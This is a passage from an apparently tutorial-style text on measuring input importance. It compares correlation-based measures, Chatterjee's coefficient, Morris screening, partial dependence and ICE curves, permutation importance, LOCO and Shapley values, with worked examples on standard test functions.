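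Plischke compared the two measures on one sample from the Ishigami function, with a dummy fourth input that has no effect. The squared correlations for the four inputs were 0.194, 0.000, 0.003 and 0.003. The correlation ratios were 0.319, 0.414, 0.019 and 0.015, close to the exact values of 0.314, 0.442, 0 and 0. The correlation ratio therefore identified x₂ as the input with the largest main effect, even though its squared correlation in the same sample was 0.000.

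The two small positive values come from averaging over finite classes. With k classes and n cases, the expected ratio for an unrelated input is (k − 1)/(n − 1), or about 0.016 for 32 classes and 2,000 cases. Using fewer classes reduces this bias but can hide real effects. For example, two classes that split x₂ at zero would have the same average output, so the ratio would show no effect of x₂.

Any method that draws a smooth curve through a scatterplot can replace the class averages. When Plischke used a moving average with too narrow a window, the curve followed the noise and the dummy's score rose to 0.042. A polynomial fit brought it down to 0.007.

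### Measures that detect any dependence

The correlation ratio compares average outputs, so it is zero for x₃ in the Ishigami function, which changes only the spread of the output. Emanuele Borgonovo proposed a measure in 2007 that can detect this input because it compares whole distributions. It averages the distance between the output's distribution at each value of the input and its overall distribution. Plischke estimated this measure from 8,192 points and got 0.204, 0.392 and 0.139 for the three Ishigami inputs and 0 for the dummy input. The dummy's score is exactly zero because the procedure discards differences that are not statistically significant, which also removes part of the real effect of x₃.

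Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of an input and the output is from independence. It is the average logarithm of p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)), where p is a probability density. Raskutti and colleagues point out that it is zero exactly when the input is marginally independent of the output. Its scale is less convenient, since it is infinite if a continuous output is an exact function of the input. Estimates also depend on how the analyst smooths the data.

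To compute distance correlation, we list the distances between the input values of every pair of cases in one table and the distances between their output values in another, subtract row and column averages from each, and correlate the two tables. In the population, the result is zero only if the variables are independent. But it is well below 1 for an exact curve such as y = x², so a low value can mean either a noisy relationship or a precise one with an unusual shape.

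Chatterjee (2019), in *A New Coefficient of Correlation*, argues that most such coefficients suit tests of independence better than measurements of strength. His own coefficient is zero in the population only if the input and output are independent, and 1 only if the output is a function of that input. To compute it, we sort the cases by the input, write down the ranks r₁, …, rₙ of the outputs in that order, and add up the jumps between neighbours:

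ξ = 1 − 3 Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ| / (n² − 1).

This version assumes that no two values are equal. If the output depends closely on the input, neighbouring cases have similar outputs, so the jumps are small. If the two are independent, the ranks are in random order and the jumps sum to (n² − 1)/3 on average, so ξ averages zero.

Here are eight cases of y = x²:

| x | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
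|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Rank of y | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The jumps are 3, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 13. A random order would give 21 on average. So ξ = 1 − 13/21 = 0.38, while Pearson's coefficient is −0.07 and Spearman's is 0.02.

The value is far below 1, even though y is an exact function of x, because the sample is small. With eight cases, ξ can't exceed (n − 2)/(n + 1), or 0.67. Dalitz, Arning and Goebbels (2023), in *A Simple Bias Reduction for Chatterjee's Correlation*, suggest dividing ξ by this maximum, which gives 0.57 here. In their simulations, the correction reduced the bias for every dependent relationship they tried, but it helped less with curves that change direction. With 100 cases of y = x², the uncorrected value would be about 0.94.

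In large samples, ξ can be interpreted much like the first-order index. Each threshold defines a variable that is 1 if the output is at or above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and the input explains part of this variable's variance. ξ is the explained variance averaged over thresholds, divided by the average total variance. Because thresholds can lie anywhere in the output's range, ξ also responds to changes in spread, so it is positive for the Ishigami x₃.

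The value of ξ depends on the order of the variables. Chatterjee applied the coefficient to Francis Galton's 1875 data on the diameters of 700 mother and daughter sweet peas, whose Pearson correlation is about 0.35. ξ was about 0.11 for predicting daughters from mothers and 0.92 for the reverse. The second value is high because each daughter diameter in Galton's table occurs with only one mother diameter. For example, all 46 daughters with a diameter of 13.77 had mothers with a diameter of 15. Chatterjee attributes this to a quirk in how the data were collected or recorded. To measure an input's influence, we sort by the input and rank the output.

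The coefficient is less good at detecting weak relationships. For an unrelated input, its standard deviation is about 0.63/√n, so with 100 cases chance alone gives a value above 0.10 about one time in twenty. Chatterjee (2022) reports in *A survey of some recent developments in measures of association* that the weakest dependence a test based on ξ can detect shrinks as n^(−1/4), compared with the usual n^(−1/2). Detecting a dependence half as strong therefore takes 16 times as many cases, rather than four times as many. In simulations, ξ did poorly on linear and monotone relationships and better on oscillating ones.

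ξ also fails when the output oscillates very fast with the input. Suppose the output is a sawtooth function of the input with 10,000 teeth, and we have 100 cases. The population value of ξ is 1, but neighbouring cases lie on different teeth, so their outputs look unrelated. Bücher and Dette (2024) prove in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient* that tests based on ξ can be no better than chance at detecting certain relationships for which its population value is 1.

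### First-order indices from one sorted sample

Gamboa and colleagues adapted Chatterjee's method to estimate first-order indices. The adapted method sorts the sample by one input and uses neighbouring cases instead of the pairs that pick-freeze creates. Neighbours have almost equal values of that input and unrelated values of the others. The estimator multiplies each output by the next one in the sorted order, pairing the last with the first, then averages the products, subtracts the squared mean output, and divides by the output variance. For the eight cases above, the estimate is 0.63, and the exact index is 1.

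To estimate the index of another input, we sort the same cases again by that input.

Gamboa and colleagues tested the estimator on the g-function, the product of (|4xᵢ − 2| + aᵢ)/(1 + aᵢ) over all inputs. They used six inputs, uniform between 0 and 1, and set aᵢ = i, so x₁ matters most and x₆ least. Each method had 700 evaluations, which pick-freeze had to divide into seven samples of 100. Over 500 repetitions, the mean squared error for x₁ was 0.0010 with sorting and 0.0096 with pick-freeze. For the other inputs, it was between 0.0016 and 0.0019 with sorting and around 0.010 with pick-freeze.

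These errors are still large compared with the smaller indices. A mean squared error of 0.0016 corresponds to a typical error of 0.04, while the exact first-order index is 0.461 for x₁ and 0.038 for x₆. The sorted sample reliably identifies x₁ as the most influential input but can't show whether x₆ has any main effect.

### Inputs that matter only in combination

All the measures so far, apart from the two that use regression on all inputs, look at one input and the output at a time. A parity function shows what this leaves out. Let

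y = sign(x₁) · sign(x₂),

with independent inputs that are uniform between −1 and 1. The output is 1 if the inputs have the same sign and −1 if they don't. As in the earlier example with two coins, fixing either input leaves both outputs equally likely, so each input on its own is independent of the output.

Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients, the correlation ratio, mutual information, distance correlation and ξ are exactly zero for both inputs. More data or a better estimator can't change this, because each input alone is independent of the output. The regression coefficients are also zero, since the function has no linear trend. Yet when x₂ is fixed, the output still varies between −1 and 1 as x₁ changes, so the total index of x₁ is 1, and so is that of x₂.

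Functions other than pure parity functions can also hide an input in this way. The earlier example equals 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ when x₃ is positive and 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ otherwise, and x₂ and x₃ have equal total indices of 0.998. Measures of dependence can detect x₂, because the output is more spread out when x₂ is far from zero, but not x₃, because 5x₂ and −5x₂ have the same distribution.

Considering several inputs together solves the problem in principle. Mona Azadkia and Chatterjee extended ξ to measure how much an input adds once other inputs are known. For the parity function, this conditional coefficient is 1 for x₁ given x₂. To estimate it, we compare the outputs of cases that are close in all the known inputs, and these become rarer as the number of inputs grows. If nine inputs are independent and uniform, a region that covers half the range of each contains about one case in 512.

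Checking pairs of inputs isn't always enough either. The product of three signs is independent of any two of its inputs, so only a measure that uses all three together can detect their influence. Checking triples takes more work, since ten inputs form 45 pairs but 120 triples. A search that adds one input at a time also fails on parity functions, because every input scores zero at the first step.

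### Unused inputs with high scores

Correlation can also give a high score to an input that the function doesn't use. Suppose we change the Friedman function's sixth input so that it has a correlation of 0.9 with x₄ and remains independent of the other inputs. The formula still doesn't contain x₆, but the correlation between x₆ and the output is now 0.9 × 0.591 = 0.532, which puts x₆ second, ahead of x₁ and x₂. Mutual information and ξ are also positive for x₆, because it carries information about the output.

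Raskutti and colleagues simulated this situation with an output that depends on three inputs, each of which has a closely correlated proxy that the formula leaves out. Correlation assigned importance to the proxies, which are relevant in the marginal sense but not in the other four senses described earlier.

In the modified Friedman example, the standardised regression coefficient for x₆ would correctly be zero, apart from sampling error, but only because the effect of x₄ is linear. In the earlier example, where x₂ and y both equal x₁², a linear regression attributes all the variation in y to x₂, even if the formula for y uses only x₁.

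Correlation between inputs can also hide an input that the function uses. Let x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let y = x₁ − 0.5x₂. The association of x₂ with x₁ exactly cancels its direct effect on y, so the correlation between x₂ and y is zero. If the inputs are jointly normal, x₂ and y are independent, and no measure of dependence between the two can detect x₂. A linear regression of y on both inputs still gives x₂ a coefficient of −0.5.

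### What a measure proves by beating correlation

The test function determines how much a measure can improve on correlation. On the g-function, every factor is symmetric about 0.5, so all six Pearson correlations are exactly zero and almost any working measure will do better. On the Friedman function, correlation already ranks x₄ first and x₁ and x₂ next, so another measure can improve on it mainly by detecting the influence of x₃. If a function is linear and its inputs are independent, squared correlation equals both the first-order and the total index, so another measure can improve on it only by reducing sampling error.

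A tie with the baseline can therefore mean that the function is nearly linear. Gamboa and colleagues compared their rank-based estimates of dependence with linear regression on a model of blood flow in the brain. The model had 160 uncertain parameters, and a linear approximation was known to work well for it. Both methods identified the same three parameters as the most influential.

When a measure does beat correlation, the inputs on which it does so show what it has detected:

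| Input | Squared correlation | First-order index | Chatterjee's ξ | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman x₄ (linear effect) | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| Ishigami x₂ (curved effect) | 0 | positive | positive | positive |
| Ishigami x₃ (changes only the spread) | 0 | 0 | positive | positive |
| Parity x₁ (matters only with x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| Unused x₆, correlated with Friedman x₄ | positive | positive | positive | 0 |

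Detecting x₂ in the Ishigami function shows only that a measure can capture a curved relationship, which Pearson's correlation ratio could already do. Detecting x₃ doesn't prove that a measure examines inputs jointly, since ξ detects it using only x₃ and the output. The parity function does test for joint examination, because a measure must use more than one input at a time to give any of the function's inputs a positive population score. A high score for the unused x₆ is an error if the test is designed to measure functional influence, but correct if it is designed to measure marginal influence.

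## What is learned by changing, shuffling or removing one input?

We can compute correlation from a table of data alone. If we have a simulator or a fitted model that we can evaluate at any input, we can change one input, hold the others fixed, and see how the output changes. This detects interactions that correlation misses. In the parity function, for example, changing the sign of x₁ always changes the sign of the output.

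We assume from here on that the inputs are independent. An input's first-order part is its first-order index times the output variance, and its total part is its total index times the same variance.

### Moving one input by a fixed step

The statistician Max Morris proposed the method of elementary effects in 1991 for simulators too slow to run thousands of times. An elementary effect is the change in the output divided by the change in one input.

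1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, and allow it only a few levels, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
2. Pick a random starting point on this grid and run the simulator.
3. Move one input by a fixed step, such as 2/3, run the simulator again, and compute the elementary effect.
4. From the new point, move another input, and continue until every input has moved once.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from R random starting points.
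6. For each input, compute the mean of the absolute elementary effects, written μ*, and the standard deviation of the signed effects, written σ.

With d inputs, this takes R(d + 1) runs, because consecutive steps in a path share a run. Using a separate pair of runs for every effect would take 2Rd, as *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) points out. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies the method to a simulator of human physiology with seven inputs. It uses 20 paths of eight runs each, or 160 runs in total, while the two-matrix design for Sobol' indices would need 45,000 with N = 5,000.

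Morris averaged the signed effects, which can cancel out. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, credit later researchers with the switch to absolute values. A large σ means the effect of a step depends on where we take it, either because the input's effect is nonlinear or because the input interacts with others. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses the average absolute effect and σ to sort inputs into three groups: negligible effects, large linear effects, and large nonlinear or interaction effects.

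We can work out the exact scores for the Ishigami function on a four-level grid, where each input takes the values −π, −π/3, π/3 and π. Moving x₂ from −π to π/3 raises the output by 5.25, and moving it from −π/3 to π lowers it by 5.25. Dividing by the step of 2/3 gives effects of 7.875 and −7.875, so the signed mean is 0 and μ* is 7.88. The same calculation gives 7.70 for x₁ and 6.25 for x₃. All three inputs also have a large σ, so they belong in the nonlinear or interacting group.

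This ranks x₂ slightly above x₁, although x₁ has the larger total index. The order also depends on the step size. As the step shrinks, μ* approaches the average absolute slope, which is 11.8 for x₁, 28.0 for x₂ and 12.4 for x₃, so x₃ then ranks above x₁. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings based on slopes can differ greatly from rankings based on the total index when a function is highly nonlinear.

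Slopes are more reliable for ruling inputs out. For inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, the total index is at most the mean squared slope divided by π² times the output variance, so an input with a small enough mean squared slope is safe to ignore. A large mean squared slope is less informative, because the upper limit it gives can exceed 1, the largest possible value of the index. For the Ishigami x₂, the limit is 7.08.

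A coarse grid doesn't guarantee this. If an input x entered a function only as sin(3πx), the sine would be zero at all four levels, so every elementary effect of x would be zero too. Kucherenko and Iooss list among the method's main drawbacks that it can miss features much narrower than the step.

### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows how the average prediction changes with one input. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, describe how to compute it and turn it into a score:

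1. Choose K values of the input.
2. For each value, copy the data and write that value into the input's column for all n cases.
3. Run the model on the copy and average its predictions.
4. Plot the K averages against the K values.
5. Use the standard deviation of the averages as the importance score.

This takes nK predictions for each input and dnK for all of them, with no retraining. The score is low when the curve is flat. For a categorical input, Greenwell and colleagues divide the range of the averages by four.

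If the model equals the generating function f, averaging over the other inputs at a fixed xⱼ gives E[f | xⱼ], which is a constant plus the main effect of xⱼ. So

variance of partial dependence = Var(E[f | xⱼ]) = first-order part.

This holds if the K values follow the input's distribution. If the input isn't uniformly distributed, an evenly spaced grid would give too much weight to its rare values.

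For the Ishigami function, the partial dependence curves for x₁, x₂ and x₃ have variances of 4.346, 6.125 and 0, so the curve for x₃ is flat. The curves for both inputs of the parity function are also flat. Partial dependence uses the whole model but averages out the interactions between inputs.

Greenwell and colleagues tested their score on 1,000 cases of y = 1 + 3x₁ − 5x₂ plus a little noise, with inputs uniform between 0 and 1. They obtained 1.48 for x₂ and 0.90 for x₁, although the paper prints the two values with the labels swapped. Their ratio, 1.65, is close to the exact value of 5/3. They stress that the score depends on the fitted model, so the model needs careful tuning.

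### One curve for each case

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed separately plotting the curves that a partial dependence plot averages together, and called them individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

1. Take one case and hold all its inputs fixed except the one of interest.
2. Give that input each of K values in turn and record the predictions, which form one curve.
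3. Do the same for the other cases.

The average of the n curves is the partial dependence curve, so computing the curves also takes nK predictions for each input. If an input has no interactions, all its curves have the same shape and differ only in height. To make differences in shape easier to see, Goldstein and colleagues shift the curves so that they all start at zero.

They demonstrated the method on the function described earlier, which equals 0.2x₁ + 5x₂ when x₃ is positive and 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ otherwise. They added noise, drew 1,000 cases and fitted boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, while the ICE curves formed two groups, one rising and one falling.

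A similar pattern appeared in data on Boston house prices. On average, the age of the homes in a district made little difference to the predicted price. But it rose with age in districts where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell in the others.

The variance of one ICE curve is the variance of the output when only xⱼ changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Averaging this variance over cases gives the total part, E[Var(f | all inputs except xⱼ)]. A single grid of predictions therefore gives both the total part and the first-order part, which is the variance of the average curve.

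### Palar's comparison of the two summaries

In their 2025 paper on sensitivity measures for engineering, Palar and colleagues turned ICE curves into a score slightly differently, by averaging the standard deviations of the individual curves. They also report how much the standard deviation varies from case to case. They evaluated both test functions directly from their formulas, so the results contain no error from fitting a model.

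| Input | Spread of partial dependence | Mean spread of ICE curves | Standard deviation of ICE spreads | Square root of exact total part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input function, x₁ | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.000 | 0.115 |
| Three-input function, x₂ | 0.003 | 2.908 | 0.000 | 2.887 |
| Three-input function, x₃ | 0.010 | 2.505 | 1.449 | 2.887 |
| Friedman x₁ | 2.176 | 2.415 | 0.856 | 2.547 |
| Friedman x₂ | 2.175 | 2.422 | 0.852 | 2.547 |
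| Friedman x₃ | 1.509 | 1.509 | 0.000 | 1.491 |
| Friedman x₄ | 2.908 | 2.908 | 0.000 | 2.887 |
| Friedman x₅ | 1.454 | 1.454 | 0.000 | 1.443 |

The three-input function is the one Goldstein and colleagues used, without the noise. Partial dependence ranks x₁ first and assigns almost no influence to x₂ and x₃, while the mean ICE spread is much higher for both than for x₁. On the Friedman function, the two measures differ only for x₁ and x₂, which interact. Both measures rank x₄ first, then x₁ and x₂, then x₃ and x₅.

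Many of the printed values are about 1% too high, probably because they were computed on an evenly spaced grid that includes both ends of the range, which slightly overstates the spread. Palar and colleagues also report scores based on Shapley values, but those for the three-input function (0.552, 1.750 and 0.750) don't match a direct calculation, which gives 0.10, 1.25 and 1.25.

The mean ICE spread ranks x₂ above x₃, although their total indices are equal. Every ICE curve for x₂ is a straight line with a slope of 5 or −5, so all have the same spread. A curve for x₃ is a step whose height depends on x₂, so its spread is 5|x₂|, which ranges from 0 to 5. The average of the squared spreads is 25/3 for both inputs. The mean spread differs only because averaging without squaring gives less weight to the cases in which x₃ matters most. Palar and colleagues prefer the standard deviation because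 it has the same units as the output, and regard the two rankings as complementary.

The mean of a set of squared numbers equals the square of the numbers' mean plus their variance, so we can recover the total part from the mean and standard deviation. For x₃ in the three-input function, 2.505² + 1.449² is 8.37, and the exact total part is 8.33. For the Friedman x₁, the same calculation gives 6.56, and the exact value is 6.49.

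Palar and colleagues prove that the mean ICE spread is at least as large as the spread of partial dependence for functions built from sums and products of one-input terms. The result holds for any function with finite variance, because the spread of an average curve can't exceed the average of the spreads. The two measures can be equal even when inputs interact, contrary to what the paper suggests. In the Ishigami function, the ICE curves for x₁ are copies of sin x₁ multiplied by 1 + 0.1x₃⁴, which is always positive, so the curves don't cancel when averaged. Both measures equal 2.08, even though the interaction between x₁ and x₃ accounts for 24% of the output variance.

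In that example, the standard deviation of the spreads is 1.84, which reveals the interaction. For x₂ in the three-input function, the standard deviation is zero, and only the difference between the two means reveals the interaction. An input has no interactions exactly when the two means are equal and the standard deviation is zero, because its total part equals its first-order part only under those conditions.

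A third measure in the paper correlates each ICE curve with the partial dependence curve and reports how much the correlations vary. It describes changes in shape, regardless of their size. In a five-input model of wind turbine fatigue, the variation was largest for wave period (0.444) and the direction of the platform relative to the wind (0.573), which hardly affected the output. The variation was 0.058 for wind speed, the most influential input.

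The turbine model was a surrogate trained on 2,000 simulations, with an R² of 0.97 on validation data. Partial dependence and the mean ICE spread both ranked wind speed first, followed by wind direction and wave height. A second surrogate predicted the drag of an airfoil from its angle of attack and eight shape coefficients, with an R² of 0.994. The two measures agreed on the four most influential inputs but differed more on some lower-surface coefficients. One of these raised drag at positive angles of attack and lowered it at smaller angles, so its partial dependence was close to flat.

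Neither engineering problem has a known answer, so agreement between the measures doesn't show that either is right. The airfoil coefficients came from existing designs and may well be correlated, which Palar and colleagues say their measures can't handle. The scores also don't show which inputs interact.

With 1,000 cases, 50 grid values and ten inputs, the curves need 500,000 predictions, while the two-matrix design with N = 1,000 estimates both Sobol' indices from 12,000. The extra predictions show the shape of each input's effect, which the indices don't provide.

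### Shuffling an input

Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when we shuffle one input's values among the cases. Unlike partial dependence and ICE curves, it requires the observed outputs.

1. Compute the model's mean squared error on cases that it was not trained on.
2. Shuffle the input's column and leave everything else in place.
3. Compute the error of the same model on the shuffled data.
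4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and average the differences.

With n cases, d inputs and R shuffles of each input, this takes n(1 + dR) predictions and no retraining.

Suppose that the output is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise with mean zero that is independent of the inputs, and that the model equals f. Before shuffling, the expected squared error is the variance of the noise. After shuffling, the case has a value of xⱼ drawn independently from the same distribution, and the prediction becomes f(x′). The expected error is now the noise variance plus the average of (f(x) − f(x′))². The column-exchange method for the total index uses the same squared difference, which averages twice the total part. The noise variance cancels, and

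permutation importance = 2 × E[Var(f | all inputs except xⱼ)] = 2 × total part.

In the earlier Ishigami example, the row that contributed about 15 to the total-index average for x₃ would contribute about 30 to the permutation importance of x₃, because permutation importance leaves out the halving.

The factor of two arises because the model uses the shuffled value as if it were the real one. Its prediction is then wrong in a random direction, which adds more error than predicting the average would. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) shows that averaging the predictions over m independent replacements before computing the error reduces the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/m, or 1.1 with ten replacements. Averaging the errors from ten shuffles, as in step 5, leaves the factor at 2.

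*MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) examined four widely used random forest implementations and found three definitions of the shuffling measure. With independent inputs, two of them approach twice the total part as the sample grows. The third approaches the total part, because it shuffles the input separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. All three give the same ranking in this setting, but we can't compare their raw scores without correcting for the factor of two.

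### Training without an input

Refitting importance, or LOCO (leave one covariate out), also compares two errors, but it removes the input before training.

1. Train a model on all d inputs and compute its error on held-out cases.
2. Delete one input and train a new model on the rest.
3. Compute the new model's error on the same held-out cases.
4. Subtract the first error from the second, and repeat the procedure for every input.

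Removing each of the d inputs in turn and retraining the model takes d extra rounds of training, which usually require far more computation than making predictions. Bénard and colleagues calculate that the total training time for random forests grows with the square of the number of inputs, since with more inputs there are more models to train and each takes longer.

Without xⱼ, the best prediction under squared error is the average of f given all the other inputs. The expected error is then the noise variance plus the variance of f around that average. If both models are the best possible ones, the noise cancels again:

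LOCO = E[Var(f | all inputs except xⱼ)] = total part.

The table gives the exact values for the Ishigami function, along with the mean ICE spread and Morris's μ* on four levels.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of partial dependence | 4.346 | 6.125 | 0 | x₂ |
| LOCO | 7.720 | 6.125 | 3.374 | x₁ |
| Permutation importance | 15.44 | 12.25 | 6.75 | x₁ |
| Mean spread of ICE curves | 2.08 | 2.47 | 1.65 | x₂ |
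| μ* on four levels | 7.70 | 7.88 | 6.25 | x₂ |

Permutation importance is twice LOCO for every input. For x₁ it exceeds the output variance of 13.85, so a perfect model with x₁ shuffled predicts worse than one that always predicts the mean output. We therefore shouldn't interpret permutation importance as a share of the variance. When inputs interact, LOCO values sum to more than the output variance, just as the total indices sum to more than 1.

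### When the model is only an approximation

A fitted model g rarely equals f. With independent inputs, shuffling a column doesn't change the distribution of the predictions. It changes only how well they match the outputs, so the squared predictions cancel in the difference between the errors and the products of prediction and output remain. This gives

permutation importance = 2 × E[Cov(y, g | all inputs except xⱼ)].

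If g equals f, the covariance becomes a variance and we get the earlier result. If the model has learned the right shape but pulls every prediction 20% of the way towards the mean, as regularized models tend to do, permutation importance falls by 20%. The variance of partial dependence falls by 36% because it squares the factor of 0.8. The ranking stays the same if the model shrinks all effects equally, but it can change if the model captures some effects better than others.

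A model can also miss an effect altogether. The best linear model for the Ishigami function is 3.5 + 0.896x₁. In this model, x₁ has a permutation importance of 5.28 and a LOCO value of 2.64, but both measures are zero for x₂ and x₃, even though the function depends on them. Half the permutation importance of x₁, divided by the output variance, is 0.191, which is the squared correlation of x₁ with the output, so shuffling the inputs of a linear model adds no information beyond correlation. Ewald and colleagues note more generally that zero permutation importance doesn't prove independence, because the model may not have learned the relationship.

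If the model gets the direction of an effect wrong, the covariance is negative and shuffling the input improves the predictions. When the model has fitted noise in an irrelevant input, that input has zero permutation importance on average in new data, but its partial dependence and ICE curves still show the spurious effect because they don't use the observed outputs.

LOCO compares two fitted models, so any difference between them affects the result. If removing an irrelevant input makes training easier, its LOCO value is negative. Fisher and colleagues argue that comparing two models doesn't measure how much either one relies on the input. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, similarly holds that LOCO describes the training procedure, while shuffling describes a single model.

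Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that refitting changes the estimation procedure, but argue that the two methods can still be compared. They treat a model as a stand-in for the process that produced the data. Under that view, LOCO and permutation importance divided by two estimate the same quantity when inputs are independent. The disagreement is again about whether to explain the model or the data.

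With independent inputs and perfect models, the two methods must rank the inputs in the same order. They ranked temperature, season and humidity differently in the bicycle rental example, so either at least one of these conditions failed or the estimates were too noisy. The inputs were not independent, because temperature varies with season.

### Noise, training data and repeats

Noise in the outputs cancels on average in both LOCO and permutation importance, but it makes the estimates less precise. With a perfect model, shuffling changes the squared error of one case by (f(x) − f(x′))² + 2ε(f(x) − f(x′)), where ε is the noise. The second term averages to zero over many cases but can be large in any one of them. If the model doesn't use the input, both terms are zero, however noisy the outputs are. Noise also makes it harder to train a good model, and the resulting model error doesn't cancel.

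Computing the errors on the training data can make an irrelevant input look important. Suppose the output is pure noise with variance 1, and the model predicts each case by copying the output of the training case with the nearest value of x. The model's error on the training data is zero, because every case is its own nearest neighbour. Shuffling x gives each case the output of an unrelated case, which raises the error to about 2. On new cases the error is about 2 both before and after shuffling, so the permutation importance is correctly near zero.

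*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) gives the same reason for requiring test data independent of the model, and adds that setting data aside reduces statistical power. Random forests can avoid this loss because each tree trains on a random subset of the cases and can be tested on the rest.

A single shuffle also adds randomness to the estimate. *FORTE* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, shows that averaging over R shuffles divides the variance due to shuffling by R without changing what we are estimating. Ten shuffles is a common choice, and *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses it for most of its models.

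More shuffles can't make up for a small test set. For example, the exact permutation importance of x₃ in the Ishigami function is 6.75. With a perfect model and 1,000 test cases, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.50 after one shuffle and 0.42 after ten. Unlimited shuffles would only reduce it to 0.41, because the remaining error comes from which cases happen to be in the test set. Using 4,000 cases would halve all three standard errors.

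## How do Shapley values divide influence among the inputs?

A first-order index measures what an input explains on its own, while LOCO measures what it adds when all the other inputs are available. For f = x₁x₂ with independent, mean-zero inputs, both first-order indices are 0, so neither input gets any credit, while both total indices, which correspond to LOCO here, are 1, so the same variance is counted twice. The Shapley value takes into account what an input adds to every subset of the other inputs, and the values for all inputs always sum to the total being divided.

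The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. In our case, the players are the inputs.

### The rule and its axioms

We first need a number v(S) for every subset S of the inputs, called its worth. This is the payoff if only the inputs in S are available. The inputs then join one at a time, and each receives the change in worth when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders:

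φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain input j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factorial term is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With three inputs, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single input and 1/3 for the pair.

Shapley's formula is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

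- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the worth of all inputs minus the worth of none.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every subset receive the same value.
- **Dummy:** an input that adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- **Linearity:** if the worth is a weighted sum of two other worths, the values are the same weighted sum of the values for those two.

The converse of the dummy axiom is false. Raskutti and colleagues point out that an input can have a Shapley value of zero because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Suppose the worth of a subset is the average prediction given the values of its inputs. Let f = x₁ + x₁x₂, with independent inputs of mean zero, and take the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2. If x₁ joins first, the average prediction rises from 0 to 1. If it joins after x₂, the average prediction falls from 0 to −1. The Shapley value of x₁ is the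 average of these two changes, which is 0, although changing x₁ would change the prediction.

### What is being divided

The axioms leave the choice of v open. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, an early application to automated decisions, call this choice the quantity of interest. It might be the decision about one applicant, the acceptance rate of a group, or the gap between the rates of two groups. Three choices are common in regression:

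| Name | Worth of a subset S | The values add up to |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | average prediction for one case when only S is known | the prediction minus the mean prediction |
| Shapley effects | variance of that average prediction across cases | the output variance |
| SAGE | fall in expected prediction error from knowing S | the total fall in error |

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Art Owen proposed using Shapley values to divide the variance in 2014, according to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021). Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020).

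We can compute the SHAP values for f = x₁x₂ by hand. With neither input known, the average prediction is 0. If we know only x₁, the average is x₁ times the mean of x₂, which is 0, and the same holds if we know only x₂. If we know both, the prediction is x₁x₂. The input that joins first therefore adds nothing, and the one that joins second adds x₁x₂. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each has a SHAP value of x₁x₂/2. For x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −3, the prediction is −6 and each input receives −3.

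The variance is divided the same way. The worth is 0 until both inputs are known, when it becomes Var(x₁)Var(x₂). Each input receives half, so both Shapley effects are 0.5 as shares of the variance. If the model equals the generating function, knowing S reduces the expected squared error by the variance of the average prediction given S, so each SAGE value is also Var(x₁)Var(x₂)/2.

Shapley effects and SAGE differ when the model is imperfect. In an earlier example, a model predicted x₁ + 0.3x₅, although x₅ had nothing to do with the output. If both inputs have variance 1, the Shapley effect of x₅ is 0.09, the amount it contributes to the variance of the predictions. Its SAGE value is −0.09, because using x₅ makes the predictions worse. For the earlier model that pulls every prediction 20% towards the mean, the variance divided by Shapley effects falls by 36%, but the reduction in error divided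 by SAGE falls by only 4%.

### How to fill in absent inputs

A trained model needs a value for every input, so we have to choose values for any that are absent. Marginal sampling draws them from the data, ignoring the known inputs, then averages the predictions. Conditional sampling draws them from their distribution given the known inputs. Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we know only that a person is two metres tall. Marginal sampling would use the weights of people of any height, while conditional sampling would use only those of people about two metres tall.

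Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional sampling agree when the inputs are independent. A simpler option is to replace each absent input with a fixed reference value, or baseline. When the inputs are independent, using their means as the baseline gives the same result as sampling if the function is linear in each input while the others are held fixed, as x₁x₂ is. The results differ for f = x² with x uniform between −1 and 1, where a baseline of 0, the mean, gives x a Shapley value of x² and sampling gives x² − 1/3.

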